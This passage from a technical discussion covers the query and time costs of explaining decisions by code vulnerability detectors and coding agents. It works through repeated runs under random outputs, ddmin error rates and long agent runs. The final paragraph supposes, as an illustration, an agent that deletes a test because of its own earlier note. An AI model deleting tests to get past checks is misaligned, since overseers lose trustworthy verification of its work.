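Black-box methods also need no knowledge of the network's design, which can save work. Lutnik ran the greedy, genetic and exhaustive searches on all four detectors. The gradient software never finished on one of them, CodeT5, and Lutnik got it to work on two others only with certain old versions of a standard library. Someone who maintains one model can solve such problems once, but they add up for anyone comparing several.

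### Random answers and long runs

Most of the query counts above assume that a model gives the same answer every time. If it doesn't, the explainer has to repeat each query. Suppose a detector flags a function in 90% of runs, but in 70% after the explainer removes one line. With 20 runs per version, the standard error of the difference is 12 percentage points, so the 20-point drop could easily be chance. With 50 runs per version, the standard error is 8 points and the drop is fairly clear. At 50 runs per version, occlusion would take 450 queries for eight groups and 10,050 for 200 tokens.

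Random answers are a bigger problem for ddmin, because one wrong answer can change the rest of the search. Suppose each altered program gets its usual verdict nine times out of ten. A majority vote over five runs is then wrong in 0.9% of cases, so over 350 candidates the chance of at least one error is 95%. Voting over eleven runs lowers this chance to about 10% but raises the total to 3,850 queries. It may take fewer queries to search with fewer repetitions and then run many tests on the final program and on each version of it with one part removed.

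Falling prices reduce only some of these costs. If the cost of running a model of fixed ability fell tenfold in a year, a reduction with 350 queries would cost as much as 35 queries did a year earlier. But explaining the newest model still requires querying that model at its current price, though a cheaper model can do supporting work, such as proposing replacements or comparing outputs.

A single query to a coding agent can be a long run in which the model reads files, edits them and runs tests. If a run takes ten minutes, occlusion over eight parts of the instructions with five repetitions takes 45 runs, or seven and a half hours if they run one after another. A reduction with 350 candidates would take more than two days, even without repetitions. The explainer also has to restore the files and any other data before each run so that changes made in one run don't affect the next.

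Explaining one decision takes less computation than explaining the whole run. The explainer takes the record of what the agent had read and done up to that point, removes or changes part of it, and asks the model only for its next step. Each query requires one call to the model, and no tool has to run again. With an open-weight model, the explainer can also compute gradients on the same record, though the record may be long enough for memory to become the main obstacle.

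This method gives a narrower answer because it takes the earlier steps as given. If an agent deletes a test because of a note it wrote to itself an hour earlier, the method may correctly identify the note. Finding which instruction led the agent to write the note requires repeating the analysis at that earlier step or using complete runs.
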